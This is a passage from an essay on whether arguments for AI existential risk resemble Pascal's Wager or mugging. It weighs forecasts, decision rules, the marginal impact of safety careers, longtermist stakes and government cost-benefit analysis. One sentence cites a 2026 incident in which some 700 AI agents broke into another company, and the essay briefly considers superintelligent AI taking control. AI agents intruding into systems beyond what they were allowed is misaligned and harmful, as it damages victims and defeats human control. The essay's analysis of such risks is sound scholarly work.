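Their essay also applies its warning about Pascal's Wager to two different arguments. The first counts all the people who might ever be born, which makes existential risk everyone's top priority at every moment, and they are right to call that Pascalian. The second is that even a 1% risk to the billions now alive would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. This argument relies on an ordinary probability and fixed stakes, and they object that the 1% is made up.

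Véliz makes a shorter version of the argument, starting from how widely the forecasts vary. Nine expert forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction by 2100. She writes, in a passage that The Irish Times quotes, that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and so we can learn little about the world from them. She calls them guesses coloured by what the forecaster wants. She also thinks that panic over predictions adds to the danger, because frightened people will hand power to anyone who promises safety.

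Véliz nevertheless thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she can't regard every guess as equally good. Even their lower guess of 0.38% is not a tiny probability. It is about 1 in 260, which for eight billion people comes to 30 million expected deaths.

### Doing nothing also assumes a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk. In a comment on their essay, a reader named Aryeh Englander asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would make things worse, if nobody can estimate the risk. He accepted that a good policy should help if the risk is negligible, and asked why it should not also have to help if the risk is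 high.

Suppose a restriction would do more good than harm if the risk were above 2%. A government that rejects it because the estimates are unreliable makes the same choice it would make if it were certain the risk was below 2%. Even if it refuses to give an estimate, it still has to act as if the risk were above or below that threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the two choices are not equivalent. They say that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A person could accept this and still think the risk is 20%. Brennan thinks that people who demand certainty before acting are repeating what polluters said about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The comparison is imperfect because scientists could measure the ozone layer and had a chemical theory of what was destroying it.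 Narayanan and Kapoor find that kind of support missing for AI.

An unreliable estimate also need not be too high. Learning that a thermometer reading 40 degrees is broken removes your evidence that it is hot, without showing that it is cold. With aliens, we have a separate reason to expect no landing, since none has ever happened. A sceptic about AI can similarly argue that people have invented a great many things and none has killed everybody, which is a decent reason to start with a low estimate. How far it should lower the estimate depends on whether a machine more capable than people at everything is comparable to earlier inventions, and the sceptics and the worried disagree about that too.

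Because there is no sound method for estimating these probabilities, a campaigner who presents "10%" as a measurement claims too much, and so does a critic who concludes that the risk is negligible because nobody knows its size.

### When the probability is a range, or there is none

Some people answer the problem by stating how uncertain they are. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates allows for uncertainty of several orders of magnitude and gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this wide, and thinks it more likely than not that the risk is below 3%.

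For example, suppose you are 90% confident that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and 10% confident that it is 20%. Your average is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%. The true chance is most likely two hundred times lower than that. If you have to decide today and you maximise expected utility, 2% is still the right number to use, because your expected loss includes the bad case. But your decision might change if you knew which case you were in, so finding out could be worth a lot.

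This assumes you can say how confident you are in each figure. If you can't, you may have only a range. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of utility and has a probability somewhere between 0.1% and 20%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a precaution would remove the risk completely, though no real one would. The expected loss from doing nothing is between 1 and 200 units.

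Whatever the true probability is, you should take the precaution if it costs less than 1 unit and refuse it if it costs more than 200, so people who disagree wildly about the risk can still agree on what to do. But if it costs 50 units, it is worth taking only if the probability is above 5%. Part of the range is above 5% and part is below, so you need another rule to decide.

A cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected result across the range of probabilities is least bad. Doing nothing could have an expected loss of 200 units, so you accept the loss of 50. The choice then depends entirely on the highest estimate. If the top of the range rose to 80%, the rule would have you accept a loss of up to 800 units, even if you had learned nothing else. Stich's proposal for recombinant DNA, to use the highest figure that a responsible scientist would give, has the same weakness. Biologists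 could keep that figure down by measuring how often bacteria escape and survive. For AI, the highest figures from professors of mathematics are 60–80%, and nobody knows what measurements could lower them.

A permissive rule lets you do anything that would be best at some probability in the range, so you may either give up the 50 units or keep them. Someone whose range includes zero may refuse every precaution that requires a sacrifice, however high the top of the range is. Under this rule, a wide range weakens the claim that we *must* act against AI risk, but it gives no reason to think that people who do act are irrational.

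Finally, suppose the probability is undefined. Then you have nothing to multiply the loss by, so you can't use expected utility to decide whether to take the precaution. Likewise, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the Wager, someone who assigns no probability to God's existence has nothing to multiply the infinite reward by. You could instead choose policies that would help whether the risk is large or small, but these may be hard to find. Or you could always avoid the worst possible outcome, but that would bring back Mazzocchi's rule and forbid almost all research.

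Few people are in that position about AI. If you find both 99% and 1 in a sextillion unbelievable, you have a range, and evidence can narrow it. The upper limit would fall if very capable systems stayed within their instructions for years, and the lower limit would rise if there were more attacks like the one in the summer of 2026, when some 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

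## Whether an action changes the outcome enough

Even if everyone agreed that the probability of an AI catastrophe was 10%, it wouldn't follow that anyone should act on it. The case for acting depends on *d*, the difference an effort makes, and the baseline risk only limits how large *d* can be. A reader who works in AI safety argued in a comment on Thing of Things that even if the risk is not tiny, the amount by which a typical person can change it may be tiny.

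### God's coin

Thornley explains the objection with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger says he can make the coin land heads and will do it if you give him your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is 1 in a bajillion, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. You say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. He replies that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50%.

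His reply wouldn't persuade anyone to pay. Suppose a bajillion is 10¹⁵. The stranger makes a difference only if he is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, so *d* is half of 1 in 10¹⁵. With 10¹⁶ people at stake, paying him saves five people in expectation. If the coin were biased so that the probability of hell was 99%, paying him would save about ten. Nearly doubling the baseline risk only about doubles the expected gain, whereas good evidence that the stranger was honest could multiply it by a trillion.

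Someone who thinks AI safety is a Pascal's mugging can therefore grant that the risk is 10% and still object. In Thing of Things' example of the library with free ice cream, a 14% chance that there is ice cream today is also a 14% chance that walking to the library will get you some. With AI, the probability of a catastrophe can be many orders of magnitude higher than the probability that a given action prevents it.

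Thornley nevertheless concludes that AI safety is not a mugging, because an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe is high, or at least high enough. He thinks the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence these people through others.

He is surely right that the chance is better than 1 in a bajillion, but it could still be tiny. If each person in a chain of four had a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the next, your message would get through 1 time in 10,000. If each chance were 1 in 100, it would get through 1 time in 100 million. The president would then have to do something that prevented a catastrophe. People who want AI companies to move faster are presumably just as close to presidents.

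### One person and a government

Some people who answer the comparison with Pascal by citing a high baseline risk are talking about what a country or the whole world should do. They assume, usually without saying so, that a government could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. When a reader pointed this out, Thornley agreed that the assumption is safe enough for governments. But he had mostly seen the argument used to answer individuals who worried that the case for a career in AI safety was a Pascal's mugging, and he thought the assumption that an individual could greatly reduce the risk was far too doubtful to leave unstated.

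This difference in scale matters for Gowers too. Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute Gowers is advising, admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. He still wants mathematicians to help because he thinks the problem needs everyone who can contribute.

The assumption about governments is plausible, but it doesn't follow from a high baseline risk. Someone may put the risk at 99% because they expect every policy to fail. That person has less reason to support a testing law than someone who puts the risk at 5% but thinks the law would halve it.

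### Small shares of a large effect

One reader answered Thornley by changing his story so that a bajillion wallets, handed over together, were certain to work. In a smaller version, God will draw one ticket from a drum of a million, half of them marked "heaven" and half "hell". For each wallet, the stranger really will replace one "hell" ticket with a "heaven" ticket, which raises the chance of heaven by 1 in a million. If 500,000 people each decide that so small an increase isn't worth a wallet, everyone faces an even chance of hell, although 500,000 wallets would have made heaven certain.

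Handing 500,000 wallets to the original stranger would achieve almost nothing, because one wallet is enough if he is honest and no number will help if he is lying. So a person's tiny chance of making a difference can mean either a share of a joint effort that will probably work or the chance that the whole story is true.

Yudkowsky made the same distinction about donations. When a large project either succeeds or fails, an extra dollar may account for only a tiny part of its chance of success, but he did not think this made giving the dollar Pascalian. It would be Pascalian if the whole route to a good outcome had only a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of where the money should go. By the same test, if there is almost no chance that anybody will learn to control superhuman AI, all the work on the problem, taken together, is Pascalian.

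Voting is the usual example of an action with a small chance of changing the outcome. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, put the chance that a volunteer swings a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning merely because it combined a low probability with a high payoff. He guessed that a talented person who devoted their life to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance only ten to a hundred times lower, or between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion.

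Wiblin also objected that, under a rule of ignoring probabilities below a threshold, one person might have to avoid a project that a group of 100 should go ahead with. One could avoid the contradiction by applying the threshold to the joint effort, as Yudkowsky in effect does. But a group's chance of success shows only whether the effort is worth making, not whether it needs another person.

The comparison with voting has other limits. Voting takes about an hour and a career takes about 80,000, so the career's expected benefit has to be about 80,000 times larger to be as good a use of time. Many people vote out of duty or habit without asking whether they will decide the result, so their behaviour is weak evidence that they accept such long odds. Political scientists can estimate the chance of a decisive vote from the number of voters and how close the polls are, but nobody has comparable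 data on how much an AI-safety researcher reduces the risk of catastrophe.

### One in a million

Lewis (2023), in "Most*, small probabilities aren't pascalian", argues that people routinely and sensibly guard against risks of about 1 in a million. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, so he puts the chance of a failure on a typical flight between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash is below 1 in a million flights. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and brief for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the briefing would almost certainly land safely, so a single briefing reduces the chance of a fatal crash by far less than 1 in a million. Most people would still admire a pilot for being careful rather than think them gullible.

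Lewis also mentions the astronomers who look for asteroids on course to hit the Earth. Most people are glad that they do, even though he puts the chance of a "planet killer" at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and the difference any one telescope makes must be smaller still.

Lewis's other example is crossing the road. From British injury figures, he estimates that crossing without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who did this once a day for 80 years would make about 29,000 crossings and have roughly a 1 in 5 chance of serious injury. Because the same precaution can look trivial or vital depending on how we divide it up, Lewis would not call a probability Pascalian if at least one reasonable way of dividing it gives 1 in a million or more. He accepts that different rules might apply at 1 in 10⁶⁰, and finds 1 in 10 billion "reasonably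 pascalian".

The blog post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* sets a higher threshold, saying that nobody should dismiss a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a mugging. It also objects that people tend to bring up Pascal only when a conclusion would require them to change their lives. That may be true of many people, but someone about to give up a career has more reason to check the odds than someone about to look both ways before crossing a street.

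Lewis's aviation example is easier to accept than the case for AI safety because flights happen millions of times a year. If a procedure prevents one crash in every million flights, an airline regulator can eventually see the result in the accident records. The asteroid example is closer to AI because an asteroid big enough to devastate the planet may never hit, but astronomers can count the asteroids. Lewis allows that some of his precautions may be excessive. If so, he says, it is because their costs exceed their expected benefits, and the word "mugging" adds nothing. This is a good answer to anyone who would rule out a 1 in a million chance on principle. A prospective AI-safety researcher still has to ask whether the work would make even that much difference.

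### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose that 10,000 people working on AI safety together lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 82 million lives in expectation. On average, each person lowers the probability by 1 in a million, which saves 8,200 lives in expectation.

Gowers calculated that mathematicians as a group would save over eight million lives in expectation if they could reduce the risk by 0.1%. He doesn't claim to know that they can. The 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, because a thousandth of a 10% risk would give an expected 820,000 lives. If 1,000 mathematicians achieved that reduction, their average share would also be 1 in a million.

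Both calculations assume the joint effect, which a critic would question. The table shows how one person's contribution in the first example changes under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Difference made by one person | Expected present lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An equal share of one percentage point | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| The joint effort has only a 10% chance of achieving the reduction, and otherwise does nothing | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
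| As above, but with a 5% chance of raising the risk by one point instead | 1 in 20 million | 410 |
| The first 1,000 people achieve nine-tenths of the reduction, and you join later | 1 in 9 million | about 910 |
| If you stayed away, someone else would do 70% of what you would have done | about 1 in 3.3 million | about 2,500 |

The fourth row concerns the difference between an average and a marginal effect. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to an estimate that divided the research community's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in the field. This gives the average effect, but someone choosing a career needs to know what one more person would add. The commenter thought a community of 500 would have much more than half the chance of a community of 1,000, because the first people to arrive presumably take the most useful work.

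Returns can also rise as more people join. If 9,000 campaigners achieve nothing and the next 1,000 win a treaty that lowers the risk by one percentage point, each of those 1,000 lowers it by an average of 1 in 100,000. But nobody can tell beforehand which 1,000 will be the last.

The possibility of harm is more serious, because it can make the expected benefit negative. In the discussion of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, one reader argued that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. He advised people not to start a career in the field unless they could explain why earlier safety work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. If the chance of raising the risk by one point were 10% instead of 5%, the expected benefit in the third row would be zero. Assuming a bigger catastrophe wouldn't change this, because it would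 multiply the good and the harm equally.

Combining the assumptions in the last three rows gives a difference of 1 in 600 million, or about 14 lives over a career. For comparison, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* cites a figure from Effective Altruism UK that giving £3,000 a year to effective charities saves about 1.2 lives a year, which would be 36 lives over 30 years. A person who accepted all the pessimistic assumptions and counted only people alive today should therefore keep another job and donate. This reason for turning down a career in AI safety doesn't require any special rule for tiny probabilities.

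### Published estimates

Nobody has measured how much AI-safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the published estimates also rest on assumptions. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* presents a calculator that uses three guesses: the total risk, the share of bad outcomes that a safety community twice the size would avert, and the community's size when dangerous systems arrive. With a 10% risk, a 5% share and 5,000 people, one more person lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.05 / 5,000, or 1 in a million. Its creators expected such answers to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. An answer of 1 in a million could therefore mean 1 in 1,000, which would save an expected 8.2 million of the people alive today, or 1 in a billion, which would save about eight.

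*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low guess in which 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point. In its middle guess, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five points. Adjusted for when extinction would happen and how long people would otherwise have lived, the low guess is equivalent to about one life saved per year of work, and the middle guess to one life per five minutes of work. The author expects some safety work to do more harm than good, but notes that people disagree about whose work that is.

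*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, by an American undergraduate choosing a career, assumes that each doubling of the total research done so far removes 5% of the existing risk. The author took this figure from a forum comment for lack of better evidence. The paper also assumes that a new researcher adds 1.7 years of work, adjusted for inexperience, to a total of about 15,000 years, and that 30% of this contribution would not have happened otherwise. If the baseline risk is 0.75%, these assumptions imply that one new researcher lowers it by roughly 1 in 50 million.

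The author had attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety. One member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Substituting that figure makes the difference about 33 times larger. The author left the essay unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

| Estimate | Difference made by one person | Expected lives, out of 8.2 billion |
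| --- | --- | --- |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, low guess | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| *What is the expected value*, 0.75% baseline | about 1 in 50 million | about 150 |
| *What is the expected value*, 25% baseline | about 1 in 1.6 million | about 5,000 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, middle guess | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest, and none of the evidence behind them would settle which is closer to the truth. Someone choosing among careers should be wary of just picking the one with the highest estimate. Thing of Things describes the optimiser's curse: the option that looks best is likely to have been overestimated. The more speculative the estimates, the further the chosen option tends to fall short of its own.

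The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) built a model for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, in which users can set the values. A reader of the undergraduate's essay quoted the model's default settings for a small project on AI misalignment, meaning AI systems with goals their makers did not intend. The project has a 96.4% chance of no effect, and any effect has a 70% chance of being good, which gives about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. These settings are placeholders, but they suggest that learning whether a project helps or harms could be worth more than refining the estimate of the size of its effect.

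Scaling up a guess about a donation can show whether it is consistent with beliefs about larger sums. In the calculation that *Stop Adding Zeroes* disputes, Matthews's more generous guess was that $1,000 might lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10¹⁷. If larger sums worked in proportion, a trillion dollars would lower it by only 1 in 100 million. Anyone who thinks a trillion dollars would achieve more than that should also think $1,000 would achieve more than Matthews guessed, especially if the first dollars do the most good. But the reduction could be as small as Matthews feared if no amount of money would help or if the charity wastes what it gets.

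*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* also suggested a minimum probability to go with its calculator. It reasoned that fewer than 10 billion people are alive today, and that together they may have a large influence over the future. Someone whose chance of averting a catastrophe through AI-safety research looks much worse than 1 in 10 billion can therefore probably find a better use for their share of that influence. At exactly 1 in 10 billion, a whole career would save less than one present life in expectation, so the lives saved could justify it only if one also counted future generations.

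## How large the stakes are and on which side of the choice they lie

The size of the stakes can depend heavily on whether we count future generations. A career that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion saves less than one life in expectation if we count only people alive today. If 10¹⁶ people could live after us and we count them too, it saves a million. Philosophers call the stakes astronomical when an estimate includes everyone who could live in the far future. Critics who compare AI safety to Pascal's mugging usually have such estimates in mind.

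### A hundred million lives for a millionth of a percentage point

The figure of 10¹⁶, which the mugger also gave Pascal on his return, comes from a scenario that Bostrom described in 2013, with a billion people at a time living on Earth for another billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes his conclusion that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by "a mere one-millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and

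10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

A donor with $1 million could save about 200 people by funding bed nets against malaria, which save a life for about $5,000 according to a GiveWell estimate that Thorstad cites. On Bostrom's figure, giving the money to an organisation that works on extinction risk is better if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 50 trillion. Because the payoff is finite, the better choice still depends on the probability, but nobody could ever find out whether a $1 million grant lowers the risk by that much.

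This version of the AI-risk argument comes closest to the mugging. Its payoff isn't completely fixed. Bostrom called 10¹⁶ conservative because it leaves out possible space settlers and minds run on computers, so a supporter who fails to persuade you with 10¹⁶ can move to 10⁵² without any new evidence about the probability. Hanson's leverage penalty would count against both figures, since hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. The comparison is unfair to Bostrom in one respect, because we have good evidence that the Earth will stay habitable for a very long time, whereas Pascal has only the mugger's word for the Seventh Dimension.

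### Whether society's chances are that small

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that our effect on the far future may be the most important feature of what we do today. They illustrate the worry about fanaticism with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die for nothing. Greaves and MacAskill agree that saving the thousand seems at least permissible, and they call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways in which their argument could fail.

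Greaves and MacAskill reply to the charge of fanaticism that theories which avoid it are timid in the way Beckstead and Thomas described, and that society's chances of affecting the far future aren't that small. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, which is ten times the risk of death on those trips.

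The case is weaker for an individual donor. If the effect is proportional to the money, $10,000 lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. The closest everyday example Greaves and MacAskill find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about 1 in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason. They conclude that the probabilities may be too small for one person to act on but not for society, and they are inclined to trust the judgement about society. That seems right, since it would be strange to approve of spending the billion dollars while calling each of the 100,000 donors who provided it a fanatic.

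This reply defends particular numbers, but someone who multiplies by 10¹⁶ would usually give the same advice even if the numbers were far worse. Greaves and MacAskill do describe a case in which their argument would fail. Suppose you expect only 10¹⁴ future people, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and think $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that risk. The money would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, or one per $100,000, and bed nets would save about twenty times as many lives for the same money. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but they also list the cost-effectiveness estimates among the weakest points of their case.

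Another common reason for rejecting astronomical stakes is the view that a person who is never born has lost nothing. This objection is weaker against the worry about AI than against the worry about asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a civilisation of some kind might last for a very long time after superintelligent AI took control, so our actions might affect how well future people live instead of whether they live. Someone who sees no value in creating extra people can still care about that. The argument does require future lives to count as much as present ones, or very nearly as much. Greaves and MacAskill accept that it would fail if we valued well-being even modestly less for each year we had to wait for it.

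### How long a future there is to lose

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that more happy lives are better and that we should maximise expected value, but he objects to how longtermists count the lives. Bostrom calculates as if avoiding one catastrophe would secure humanity's whole billion-year future, but humanity could survive this century and die out in the next.

To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about 2 in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. So a change that sounds tiny over the whole future requires an enormous change in the risk per century.

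Thorstad develops the point in *High risk, low reward* with a simple model. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century and some chance of each later one:

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*

Now suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*, so our effort is worth

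*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving the risk has the same value whether it starts at 20% or 2%, and removing it altogether is worth no more than one century of human life. When the risk is high, the future we would save is likely to be short, so a reduction of a fixed size, such as one percentage point, is worth less, although people who expect doom usually assume it is worth more.

The table applies this reasoning to Bostrom's risk reduction of 1 in 100 million and his population of a billion. It allows for a different level of risk in later centuries than in this one.

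| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Lives saved by a reduction of 1 in 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 10 million |
| None | 10 million (Bostrom's whole billion years) | 100 million |

If the risk stays high, assuming that each century is better than the last adds only a little to the value of reducing it. Thorstad considers a future whose value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is a hundred times as good as this one. If the risk is 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century. Assuming that we could lower the risk in every later century also adds little. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth forever is worth five-ninths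 of a century.

These corrections can reverse a practical decision. Thorstad revisits Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological threats. On their most favourable model, the programme saves a year of human life for between 13 cents and $5. If total risk is 20% per century and the programme's effect is limited to this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, while the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

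Longtermists can recover the large numbers by arguing that we live in a "time of perils". On this view the risk is high now, because people have invented ways to destroy themselves before learning to manage them, but will fall very low if we survive this period. Thorstad doesn't think the evidence for this is good. Someone who expects a well-controlled superhuman AI to protect humanity from every later danger has a reason to believe the risk will fall that far, but that expectation is another prediction with no track record.

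Suppose you give the time of perils a probability of only 1%. With that probability you expect a later risk of 1 in a million per century, and otherwise you expect 20%. Bostrom's reduction then saves

0.01 × 10 million + 0.99 × 50 ≈ 100,000 lives

Nearly all of these lives depend on a theory that you think is almost certainly false. The stakes are large again, but only because you have multiplied a small probability by a vast payoff a second time. Thorstad's argument therefore makes the size of the stakes as doubtful as the probability of the catastrophe, though it doesn't prove that the expected value of the future is modest.

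### Counting people now alive

None of this affects the eight billion people already alive. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should base their policy on these people. They object that the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it supports not only more spending on preventing catastrophes but also extreme sacrifices by the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, which they say voters would never accept.

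Their alternative is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which the US government already uses for roads and pollution. Officials look at how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses figures between about $7 million and $16.5 million per death prevented.

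Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume that it would lower the probability of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. They work out the benefit to the United States as follows:

1. Fewer than nine billion people will be alive, so a catastrophe of this size would give each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it.
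2. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and each year of waiting reduces its value by 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes even though every assumption about money is cautious. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package would pass even if only their benefits counted.

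The assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 points has much less support. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and say it seems plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They offer this as an illustration, not a full defence, and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. For the baseline they rely mainly on Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 1.85% per decade, so a reduction of 0.1 points would remove roughly a twentieth of the total risk. That sounds achievable, but it is still a guess. If the package managed only 0.05 points, the cautious calculation would put the benefit at $323 billion, and the package would fail the test because it costs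 $400 billion.

As in an ordinary bet, a plausible change in the probability reverses the decision, and nobody can restore the original decision by naming a larger payoff.

AI is a small part of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance, while most of the money goes to pandemic preparedness, such as protective equipment, prototype vaccines and monitoring waste water for new pathogens. The result for the whole package therefore doesn't show that the AI spending is worthwhile. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000.

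People who find Ord's 10% too high can use the forecasts from the 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses them to estimate the value of reducing risk, counting only people now alive and only the years up to 2050. At $7 million per life and a discount of 3% a year, removing one hundredth of the AI risk is worth $8.4 billion, so a $10 billion programme would have to remove a little over one hundredth of the risk to justify its cost.

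### What each version can justify

The two ways of counting give the same answer for cheap measures and different answers for expensive ones. The table's middle column uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures for American lives. The last column counts 10¹⁶ future lives at $7 million each, with no discount for time.

| Cost of the policy | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies it, counting Americans over the next decade | The same, counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
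| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 7 trillion |
| $400 billion | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 175 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 650 | 1 in 70 billion |
| $3 trillion | 1 in 215 | 1 in 23 billion |

Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against the mixture in the last column, which combines longtermism's count of lives with the price per life that governments use. A government that funded everything on those terms would spend far more than its citizens would accept. It might pay researchers large salaries to avoid technologies that carry even a very small risk. It might also build underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation, and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for them.

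The middle column supports a more limited programme, but it does not rule out drastic action. A long halt to AI development could easily cost trillions of dollars. At $3 trillion, it would have to lower the risk over the decade by almost half a percentage point. Ord's figure, spread evenly over the century, makes the AI risk about 1% per decade, so the halt would have to remove nearly half of it. Someone who puts the risk this decade at 10% could well think a halt would lower it by almost half a point, but someone who puts it at 0.1% has to oppose the halt, because the entire risk is smaller than the reduction needed.

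Some policies are worth their cost only if several countries share it. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries that split the bill would all gain.

Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. This is believable where the cheapest measures account for most of the reduction in risk. It is harder to believe for AI if the critics of safety research are right and only an expensive international agreement would help much. Shulman and Thornley allow some purely longtermist spending, especially on refuges that would help civilisation recover. They think governments should pay for these when present citizens want them.

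A private donor has to compare AI safety with other charities. Suppose $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, and the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. The money then saves 82,000 of them in expectation, at about $12,000 each. A government that will pay $7 million to save a life should be willing to pay that, but a donor who can save someone from malaria for $5,000 should buy bed nets instead. So one can think that present lives alone justify public spending on AI safety, and also that a donor needs either a more favorable estimate or some concern for future generations to choose it over malaria.

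### What waiting could cost

The calculations so far count the cost of a precaution only in money. If the precaution delays AI, people who would otherwise have lived may also die. Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation could deprive today's citizens of life-extending technologies, including cures for diseases.

Around 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 60 million deaths, so the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many present lives as it lost. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, 0.07 points would be enough. These are ordinary probabilities, and people who accept the same facts could disagree about whether a year's delay would reduce the risk that much. An eighty-year-old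 who expects to die soon without new medicine might also reasonably accept more risk than a twenty-year-old would.

The same delay looks much less serious when future generations are counted. The 60 million deaths are the same expected loss as a 1 in 170 million chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives. In Bostrom's scenario, even losing a whole year of the future would mean only ten million fewer lives, equivalent to a 1 in a billion chance of losing all 10¹⁶. The choice between present and future lives therefore affects whether to wait as well as how much to spend. For people now alive, speed could be worth a noticeable risk, while for a longtermist almost any gain in safety is worth waiting for.

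Delay may also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Shulman and Thornley note that companies and nations racing to build human-level AI may cut corners. They add that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead, so if everyone else is cautious, the decision can be left to the least careful developers.

Suppose a careful company has a 75% chance of building superhuman AI first, and its system would have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careless rival has the other 25%, and its system would have a 12% chance of causing one.

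| What happens | Chance that the careful company is first | Total risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody pauses | 75% | 6% |
| The careful company pauses and learns nothing | 50% | 8% |
| The careful company pauses and halves the risk from its own system | 50% | 7% |
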